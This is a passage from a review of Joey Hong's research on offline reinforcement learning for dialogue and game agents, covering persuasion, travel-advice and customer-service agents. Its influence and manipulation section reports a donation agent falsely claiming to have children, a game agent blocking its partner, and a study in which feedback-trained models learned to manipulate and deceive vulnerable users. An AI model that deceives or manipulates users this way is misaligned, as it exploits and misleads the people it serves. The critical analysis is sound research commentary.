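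These are team scores, so they may partly reflect better play by the agent. As evidence that the partner's behaviour changed too, the paper describes a game in which the human dropped an onion to use a plate the agent had just left nearby, but one game doesn't show how often this worked.

### Following a partner whose plans change

Leaving a plate out can help no matter what the partner is planning, but some kinds of influence depend on the partner's plan. An agent can steer its partner towards tomatoes by standing in front of the onions, which only makes sense while the partner is heading for the onions. Hong and colleagues therefore built a second version that estimates the partner's hidden strategy. The strategy is similar to the user type in latent bandits, except that it can change during a game and has no predefined categories.

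A neural network called an encoder reads the last four states and produces a probability distribution over $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the strategy. Nobody labels the strategies in the recordings. Instead, a second network has to predict the partner's action from $z$, so $z$ is only useful if it captures what the partner is up to. For *Overcooked*, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(\tilde a\mid z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(z\mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\right],$$

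where $h$ is the recent history, $f$ is the encoder, $d$ is the predictor, $\tilde a$ is the partner's action and $p_0$ is the estimate from the previous step. The second term discourages the estimate from jumping around. Conservative Q-learning then learns values $Q(s,a,z)$ that depend on the strategy as well as the state.

For this experiment, the researchers recorded 20 new games in each of two kitchens where players could block each other. The player in the agent's position knew that tomato soup earned double, while the other player knew only that they were missing some information. This difference in knowledge encouraged attempts at influence, so the experiment tests whether the agent can adapt its influence, not whether it can invent new kinds. Hong and colleagues leave open whether one method can both adapt influence and invent new kinds.

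Science News Explores reports that the new agent scored roughly 50% more than the version without a strategy estimate. The researchers were surprised that it also beat an agent that had the same history but no separate training to represent the strategy. They suggest that learning to read the partner and learning to influence the partner are easier as separate tasks. In one game, the agent blocked the onions until its partner stopped going for them.

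### Writing the conversations to learn from

In a conversation, as in a shared kitchen, what one side does affects what the other does next. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, had already applied offline RL to recorded conversations in which people bargained over items for sale. They avoided training against a simulated buyer because an agent can exploit flaws in the simulation and end up producing unintelligible language. Most tasks, however, have no suitable recordings.

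In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write conversations for training. When they prompted the model to act as a travel agent, it tended to send long lists of questions or suggestions. They reasoned that it was good at imitating how people talk but poor at steering a conversation towards a goal. So they had it write both good and bad conversations, and used reinforcement learning to find which replies lead to success.

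In the travel task, the agent has to choose an activity from a list of 18 that a customer will like. GPT-3.5 first invents types of customer, including an adventurer, an indecisive traveller and someone on a tight budget. It then writes a dialogue for a given customer type, favourite activity and outcome (success or failure). Finally, it revises the dialogue so that the customer reveals preferences gradually and ends pleased or displeased to match the outcome.

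In one example from the paper, the prompt asked for a failed conversation between a travel agent and a budget-conscious customer who likes food tours. In the first draft, the customer rejects a tour of Italy because they have already been there and a $1,000 tour of Spain because it is too expensive, but happily accepts a $150 package in Paris, which makes the conversation a success. In the revised version, the agent replies that all the food tours are over budget, and the customer leaves to look elsewhere. Without the revision, a good recommendation would have been labeled a failure in the training data.

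The researchers produced 50,000 dialogues like this for the travel task and another 50,000 for a teaching task, in which the agent explains a reinforcement learning concept to someone whose background it does not know. "Zero-shot" in the title means the method needs no human conversations for the task, though people still have to write the prompts.

### Training a small agent on them

The agent is a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The state is the conversation so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The only reward comes at the end and is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

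Hong and colleagues trained the agent with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022). Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions that are not in the data, so ILQL learns a value $V(s)$ for each state from the recorded tokens alone. It fits $V$ to the Q-values of those tokens but penalises estimates that are too low more than estimates that are too high, by a factor of four in the dialogue paper. This moves $V$ towards the value of the best recorded continuation. For example, if half the recorded continuations are worth 0 and half are worth 1, $V$ is 0.8 rather than the average of 0.5. ILQL then fits each Q-value to the immediate reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state.

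During a conversation, these values adjust the probabilities of an ordinary language model:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the language model and $\beta$ sets how much weight the learned values get. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a token that begins a list of suggestions and 0.3 to one that begins a question. If $Q-V$ is −0.1 for the list and 0.2 for the question, then with $\beta = 4$ the probability of the question rises from 0.3 to 0.59. The language model keeps the reply fluent, and the learned values make replies that tend to lead to success later more likely.

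In the food-tour dialogue, telling the customer that there is nothing cheaper leads to a reward of 0. If a cheaper offer pleases a similar customer in other dialogues, the agent can learn to answer complaints about price that way. The paper gives a similar example, in which the trained agent suggested budget-friendly shopping to a customer who liked shopping but worried about the cost of a luxury tour. Two other agents, one that imitated all of the same 50,000 dialogues and one that imitated only the successful ones, promised to respect the budget but suggested nothing.

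### The 2023 results

Twelve people talked to the trained agent and to a prompted GPT-3.5, three times each per task, without knowing which was which. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to gather information about the user. The average ratings out of 5 were:

| | Teaching, GPT-3.5 | Teaching, trained agent | Travel, GPT-3.5 | Travel, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
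| Natural dialogue | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The researchers also tested the travel agents on 50 simulated customers. The trained agent's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, against 18% for prompted GPT-3.5. Within 15 messages, counting both the agent's and the customer's, the trained agent succeeded with 86% of customers and GPT-3.5 with 82%, a difference of two customers.

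The ratings from real people are the better evidence, although there were only 12 of them. GPT-3.5 both generated the training dialogues and simulated the customers, so the agent was tested on the same model that had produced its training data. The simulated customers were also too easy a test. Each had a specific favourite activity in its prompt and often gave straightforward answers, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, whereas real people may not know what they want.

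Some of the trained agent's advantage with real users may also come from brevity. In the simulated test, its messages averaged 43 tokens, compared with 118 for GPT-3.5's. A prompt that asked for one short question at a time might have narrowed the gap, and the results are weak evidence of how well later models would do with a prompt alone.

The comparison with imitation is even narrower because it focuses on behaviour that was rare in the training data. Hong and colleagues chose such behaviour because they expected the two approaches to perform about equally well in typical conversations. They played the difficult users themselves, prepared three openings per task and asked the participants to rate the resulting dialogues. In the teaching task, overall satisfaction was 3.7 for the RL agent and at most 1.8 for the imitators. In the travel task, it was 3.4 for the RL agent and at most 1.9 for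 the imitators, but the ratings for useful questions were almost the same, at 2.6 and 2.5. These results support the claim that RL helps an agent recover when a user is difficult, at least in the cases the researchers chose, but they don't show how often such cases come up.

### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Generating conversations from scratch works less well if the language model rarely produces a successful one. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) started from real conversations and improved them, reasoning that a mistake is easier to spot after seeing how the other person reacted.

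GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation, picks out three replies that could have been better and writes a replacement for each. The method keeps the conversation up to one of these points, chosen at random, and inserts the new reply. A second model writes the rest, and a language model scores the result using examples from the original data. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on human conversations because untuned models simulated people who were too agreeable. They also trained a version on the least successful quarter of the data to imitate people who are hard to persuade. The new conversations expand the dataset to five times its original size, and ILQL trains an agent with 7 billion parameters on all of it.

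In the main test, the agent tried to persuade people to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. The original data held 1,017 such conversations. With 15 real users, the agent's average reward, which measured the donation, was 0.57, compared with 0.52 for an agent trained on conversations invented from scratch and 0.51 for the best prompted version of GPT-3.5. The standard deviations were between 0.4 and 0.75, and each agent had at most 45 conversations, so these differences could easily be chance. With simulated users, the new method scored 0.85 and the next best 0.64, a statistically significant difference over 400 conversations per method. Users rated a plain imitator slightly higher than the agent for relevance, 3.8 against 3.7, although the paper says the agent did best on every measure.

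The method looked more useful in a second test, on emotional support. Users' negative feelings fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for the next best agent. The helpfulness rating was 4.2, against 3.4.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

The strongest results in both dialogue papers depend on simulated users. For several years, researchers rarely checked simulated users against real ones, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons in interactive settings were still rare.

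*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the largest check so far, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The simulated users were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and they lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, and the simulated users also gave more positive feedback. This matches what Hong and colleagues noticed about untuned models in 2024. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating assistants.

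The two conclusions can both hold, because a simulator that makes every agent look better can still rank the agents correctly. The ranking is less trustworthy when only one of the agents has trained on conversations from the same simulator, as in the 2023 travel test. Cooperative simulated users are also a problem for training, because an agent can't learn to handle frustration that never occurs in its data.

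### Influence and manipulation

An agent that learns how people respond may also learn to take advantage of them, and rewarding only the outcome does not prevent this. The *Overcooked* reward counts only soup, so it does not distinguish between leaving a plate nearby, which gives a partner an extra option, and blocking the onions, which takes one away. Micah Carroll, a Berkeley computer scientist who did not work on the study, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a game but could be dangerous if an AI kept people away from places or information. Carroll added that people still lack good ways to say which kinds of influence they accept.

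Hong, Dragan and Levine write that an agent that can influence people can coach a partner who knows less than it does, but can make people do worse if it has the wrong objective. They give the example of recommender systems, which can waste people's time and increase polarisation. They call giving agents proper uncertainty a crucial next step. Errors in reward inference therefore matter more when an agent can also change how people behave.

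In the 2024 paper, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman persuasion could cause harm and that their method could be used for bad purposes. They respond that they focus on relatively benign tasks, emotional support and raising money for children. This is a weak safeguard, because an agent can pursue a good cause dishonestly. In one dialogue, which they present as an example of adapting to the user, the user mentions having children to worry about. The agent replies that it has children of its own and that it hurts to see them suffer. This is false, and a reward based on the donation gives the agent no reason to avoid saying it.

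Later work from Dragan's group studied the problem directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating the others normally, which would make the manipulation hard to detect in an average score. Additional safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because these users were also simulated, the experiments show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would work on real people.

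## Training language models for multi-turn tasks (2023 to 2026)

The dialogue papers compared ILQL with imitation and prompting but not with other kinds of reinforcement learning. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for such comparisons. Hong was the fifth of eight authors on the paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. Each of the eight tasks comes with a fixed dataset for offline training and a simulator that plays the other side, so researchers can test an agent without recruiting people. In the five text games, the agent finds its way through a maze or a house, or plays Wordle, chess or chess endgames. In the three dialogue tasks, it plays 20 Questions, works out which city someone comes from, or sells a car.

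The researchers deliberately included a lot of bad play in the datasets, so that doing well requires stitching. In the maze data, for example, only 11% of episodes reach the goal. For the two guessing games, GPT-3.5 wrote an initial 1,000 conversations. The researchers then trained two GPT-2 models on these, one to ask questions and one to answer them, and had the models talk to each other to produce 100,000 conversations per game.

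Two of the offline methods learned values. ILQL uses the Bellman recursion, while a simpler Monte Carlo method fits each value to the reward that followed in the same episode. The main online method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The model attempts the task, and PPO then makes the tokens in better-than-expected attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. Rewards below are scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible, 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the maximum. All the trained agents were versions of GPT-2.

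| Task | Cloning, best episodes only | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| 20 Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess the city | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car sales | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

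The best reinforcement learning method for each task beat cloning, but no method was best on every task. PPO did best in the endgames, where it could try moves that were missing from the data, but its training was often unstable. GPT-4 led in the guessing games, perhaps because the closely related GPT-3.5 had generated the original conversations.

Of the two offline methods, ILQL did better in the maze and Wordle, but the Monte Carlo method did better in all three dialogue tasks, and in car sales ILQL fell below the dataset's average. The dialogue results are surprising because ILQL should be stronger in principle, since its recursion can improve on the recorded behaviour repeatedly and the Monte Carlo method can do so only once. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the recursion is harder to scale to complex text.

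### Storing values in token probabilities

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) attributed part of this problem to a mismatch between Q-learning and how language models are pretrained. A language model's last layer gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. Methods like ILQL add a second output layer, a value head, which starts with random weights and must learn each token's value. The head can use the network's internal representation of the text, but it ignores the probabilities, which already contain a lot of knowledge about which replies make sense. It also learns by regression towards targets that shift as the estimates change, which tends to become unstable in large networks.

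Q-SFT has no value head. It trains the token probabilities themselves to represent values, using a weighted version of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the data contain token $a$ in state $s$, followed by reward $r$ and state $s'$. The weight on that token is

$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a'\mid s')}{\pi_\beta(a'\mid s')},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model is learning and $\pi_\beta$ is the probability of the token in the data, which a separately fine-tuned copy of the model estimates. Training then maximises the average of

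$$w\log p(a\mid s) + \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{a'\ne a}\log p(a'\mid s),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With $w = 1$, this is plain imitation. With a smaller weight, the recorded token gets less of the probability and all the other tokens share the rest equally. The method assumes that the total reward of an episode is at most 1, so that a value can double as a weight.

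For example, suppose at some point in a sales conversation the data contain "ask" 20% of the time, with a value of 0.5, and "recommend" 80% of the time, with a value of 0.25. With a large vocabulary, the learned probabilities are about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "ask" and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for "recommend". The remaining 0.7 is spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. Dividing by the data probabilities recovers the values, 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is why the formula for $w$ includes that division.

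Hong and colleagues state a theorem that for any action whose value is not negligible, the learned probability satisfies

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; p(a\mid s) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a).$$

They conclude that the method learns a conservative estimate of the value, much as conservative Q-learning does. But the proof of the upper bound has a gap, because the division can inflate the targets. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the leftover 0.7 in the example gives each other token a probability of about 0.000014. If one of those tokens is worthless but has a probability of 0.00002 in the data, dividing by that probability gives it a value of 0.7, more than the 0.5 for "ask". The maximum then selects the worthless token and passes the inflated value back to the previous step, where the learned probability can exceed the true value. Excluding very rare tokens from the maximum would avoid this.

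The rule for choosing actions has a separate problem. Like ILQL, Q-SFT adjusts the probabilities of an imitating model, but it puts the undivided probability in the exponent:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta p(a\mid s)}.$$

In the example, this makes the better action less likely. At $\beta = 1$, the setting for all the paper's natural-language tasks, the probability of "ask" falls from 20% to 18%, whereas dividing first would raise it to 24%. At $\beta = 8$, which the researchers used for chess, it falls to 10%, and dividing first would raise it to 65%. An action that makes up 20% of a large dataset has plenty of data behind it, so caution doesn't justify the difference. The undivided rule favours a better action only if its advantage in value is large enough to offset its rarity in the data.

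The experiments used the undivided rule and still gave good results. The language agents were versions of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, except in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with images, which used the larger LLaVA-1.6 model. The prompted models were GPT-3.5 and, for ALFWorld, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The earlier value-based methods were ILQL for the games and ALFWorld, ArCHer for the shopping task WebShop, and Q-transformer for the robot arm.

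| Task | Cloning | Earlier value-based method | Q-SFT | Prompted larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (reward) | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| 20 Questions (reward) | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| WebShop (score) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ALFWorld (mean success, six task types) | 14% | 10% | 22% | 21% |
| Robot arm, pick up object | 44% | 92% | 94% | – |
| Robot arm, place object | 32% | 68% | 64% | – |

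Q-SFT clearly beat cloning on all of these tasks, so the values help. It beat earlier value-based methods only on the tasks that started from a pretrained model. The Wordle and robot agents started from random weights, and on those tasks the methods performed about equally well. This fits the explanation that a value head makes poor use of what the model learned in pretraining. So does a test on 20 Questions with a tenth of the data, in which Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with larger versions of GPT-2. The paper does not compare the undivided rule with the divided one, so the correction might improve the method further.

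### Advising a model that nobody outside the company can train

Q-SFT works by changing a model's weights, but companies usually offer their strongest models only as a service. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) instead trained a small separate network and used its predictions to guide GPT-4.

Before each move, GPT-4 writes a thought, such as a plan to mention a charity's achievements. A neural network then predicts how likely that thought is to lead from the current state to a particular future state, such as the donor losing interest. This kind of network is called a goal-conditioned value function. To train it, the researchers took recorded episodes from a weaker prompted agent and picked a random later state in each as the goal. A language model summarised the states and turned the text into lists of numbers, so the network needed only two hidden layers.

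During a task, GPT-4 generates two good and two bad possible outcomes of acting on its thought, and the network estimates the likelihood of each. GPT-4 is then given these results and may revise its thought once. In one example from the paper, a donor called donations a waste of money, and GPT-4's initial plan was to talk about the charity's accomplishments. The network estimated a 0.11 chance that the donor would become intrigued and a 0.58 chance that they would stay unconvinced. GPT-4 then revised its plan to offer financial reports and endorsements instead.

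The training method behind these numbers, a relative of ILQL, leans towards the best recorded way of reaching each goal. The number for a bad outcome therefore estimates how likely that outcome would be if the agent went on to seek it, which can be higher than the real risk.

The researchers tested the method on WebShop, on the charity donation task with simulated donors, and on Avalon, a five-player game of hidden roles. In Avalon, the agent plays Merlin, who knows which two players are evil and has to help the good side without revealing that he knows. The researchers compared the method mainly with search methods, which simulate several possible continuations before each move.

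| Method | WebShop score | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline ArCHer, trained GPT-2 | 57.3 | 18% | $0.31 |
| GPT-4, prompted to reason first | 55.1 | 21% | $0.54 |
| Best search method, 5 simulations | 63.2 | 31% | $0.52 |
| Best search method, 30 simulations | 77.1 | 42% | $0.78 |
| Planning without Search | 78.2 | 47% | $0.87 |

The small leads over the slower search methods could be chance, since each result comes from 100 test runs. The time saving is more convincing. A decision took 5 seconds in WebShop and 6 in Avalon, compared with 46 and 62 for the best search methods. The comparison with ArCHer is poor evidence about whether training works better than advice, because GPT-2 is far weaker than GPT-4. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that using different models limits the experiments.

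When the researchers replaced the four outcomes with a single likelihood of success, the method did no better than prompting in WebShop and persuasion. It also lost most of its advantage when GPT-4 had to choose among five thoughts instead of revising one. However, the researchers did not test a version in which GPT-4 imagines the outcomes and estimates their likelihoods itself, so some of the gain may come from thinking about what could go wrong and not from the trained network. Each new task also needs its own network and data.

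### A critic that writes text

*Planning without Search* requires GPT-4 to query the network at every step. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC), Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the agent to make the better choice directly. The work was a collaboration between Berkeley and ByteDance, and Hong's homepage listed it as under submission.

An ordinary critic scores an action with a number. A low score indicates that the action is bad but not how to fix it, so the agent has to find a better action by trial and error. NLAC's critic writes a comment instead. For example, if a customer-service agent is about to change an order without checking who the customer is, the critic could predict that the change will break the company's rules and explain why. The agent could then ask for identification.

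A single language model plays every part, with a different prompt for each:

1. The model proposes an action and writes a short summary of what will probably happen next, including whether the task will succeed.
2. After the action, the model sees the real next state and predicts the future again from there. It combines the real step and the new prediction into one description, and training makes the first prediction more like this description.
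3. The model turns its predictions into a critique, rewrites the action in the light of it, and learns by supervised fine-tuning to produce the rewritten action straight away.

The second step is a version of the Bellman recursion for text, in which each prediction is trained using a later one. It needs only one recorded step at a time, so the model can reuse old attempts. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already described an algorithm called natural language actor-critic. According to Hong and colleagues, that algorithm makes its evaluations by putting many complete attempts into the prompt, which becomes impractical when attempts are long. They also proved that their own method's critiques can preserve the ranking given by the true Q-values, but only under assumptions they admit are difficult to ensure in practice.

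The main competitors were PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method without a critic. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, and each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, even if one early mistake caused the failure. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

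The table shows success rates in 20 Questions and τ-bench. The agents trained only on the retail part of τ-bench, so the airline part tests how well they generalise. The first figure in each cell is for a model with 7 billion parameters and the second for one with 32 billion.

| Method | 20 Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17% / 24% | 31% / 52% | 14% / 41% |
| GRPO | 18% / 26% | 32% / 49% | 11% / 39% |
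| Earlier text-based method | 26% / 32% | 25% / 44% | 16% / 31% |
| NLAC, new attempts only | 26% / 32% | 42% / 56% | 22% / 43% |
| NLAC, half reused attempts | 26% / 31% | 39% / 58% | 21% / 41% |

The paper reports a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning in 20 Questions and retail. That matches the smaller model's results, but the larger model's retail score rose only from 52% to 56%, a relative gain of about 8%. The advantage may shrink further with stronger models. In 20 Questions, the earlier text-based method did as well as NLAC, although it needed five times as many attempts for each training step. On competition mathematics, where the agent gives a single answer and has no later steps to predict, NLAC had no consistent advantage.

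Efficiency is a stronger argument for NLAC. Reusing old attempts halved the number of new ones it needed, with little loss in performance. NLAC can also learn from tasks in which every attempt fails. Hong and colleagues calculate that on τ-bench it needed up to nine times fewer attempts than GRPO and PPO for the same number of training steps.

Hong and colleagues also tested the critic separately by having another language model convert the critic's comments into a probability of success. These probabilities explained 33% of the variation in retail outcomes, up from 18% before training. An ordinary numerical critic predicted outcomes better, explaining 41%. The written comments seem to help because the agent can use them to decide what to change. The larger model scored 56% on retail tasks with this method, but 51% when it used the same kind of critic only to pick the best of several proposed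 actions.

The newest paper that ML Anthology lists for Hong is *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025). It uses spare outputs of a language model to predict, at every token, how good the model's answer will be and how much longer it will take. Using these predictions to decide which attempts to continue gave up to 12% higher accuracy on mathematics problems than majority voting, with the same or less computation on average.

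### Value-based methods and current practice

Most work on training language model agents in 2026 uses policy gradients and has the agent make new attempts at its tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". One reason is that GRPO doesn't need PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the model it helps to train and adds a lot of memory and computation (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). GRPO uses the average reward of a group of attempts instead.

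Critics still have advantages. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on control tasks, mathematics and multi-turn work in a computer terminal, and found that neither is always better. A critic reduces noise in the training signal but can introduce systematic errors. Larger batches average out the noise but not those errors, so PPO generally led with small batches and GRPO often caught up or overtook it with large ones. This suggests that critics are most useful when attempts are scarce, as in conversations with real people. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also trains a critic, which predicted outcomes better than PPO's late in training, but the difference could be chance because there was only one run per model size.

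These results support Q-SFT only indirectly, because PPO uses its critic to grade attempts, while Q-SFT uses values to choose tokens. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) covers methods that, like Q-SFT, use values to choose tokens. It concludes that these methods take more work to adapt to a language model, but that recent versions have learned from less data and trained more stably than policy-gradient methods.

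Two papers support offline training. For code, online methods generate and check new programs throughout training, which takes time and computing power. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used existing datasets instead and found that this improved models, especially small ones. *Offline RL by Reward Weighted Fine Tuning for Conversation Optimization* takes an approach close to Q-SFT, fine-tuning on recorded conversations weighted by their reward. It reports large gains over methods based on imitation and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the conversations were short and of fixed length, so planning ahead mattered less.

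Hong's own work gives limited evidence on how fully offline training compares with policy gradients. Abdulhai and colleagues tested the two directly, and the better of ILQL and the Monte Carlo method outscored PPO in seven of ten tests. However, the agents were versions of GPT-2, and PPO had fewer than 100,000 samples to learn from. Q-SFT also learned only from fixed data, but it was compared only with imitation, prompting and other offline methods. NLAC was compared with both GRPO and PPO, but even the version that reused old attempts took half of each batch from new ones, so it was not fully offline.
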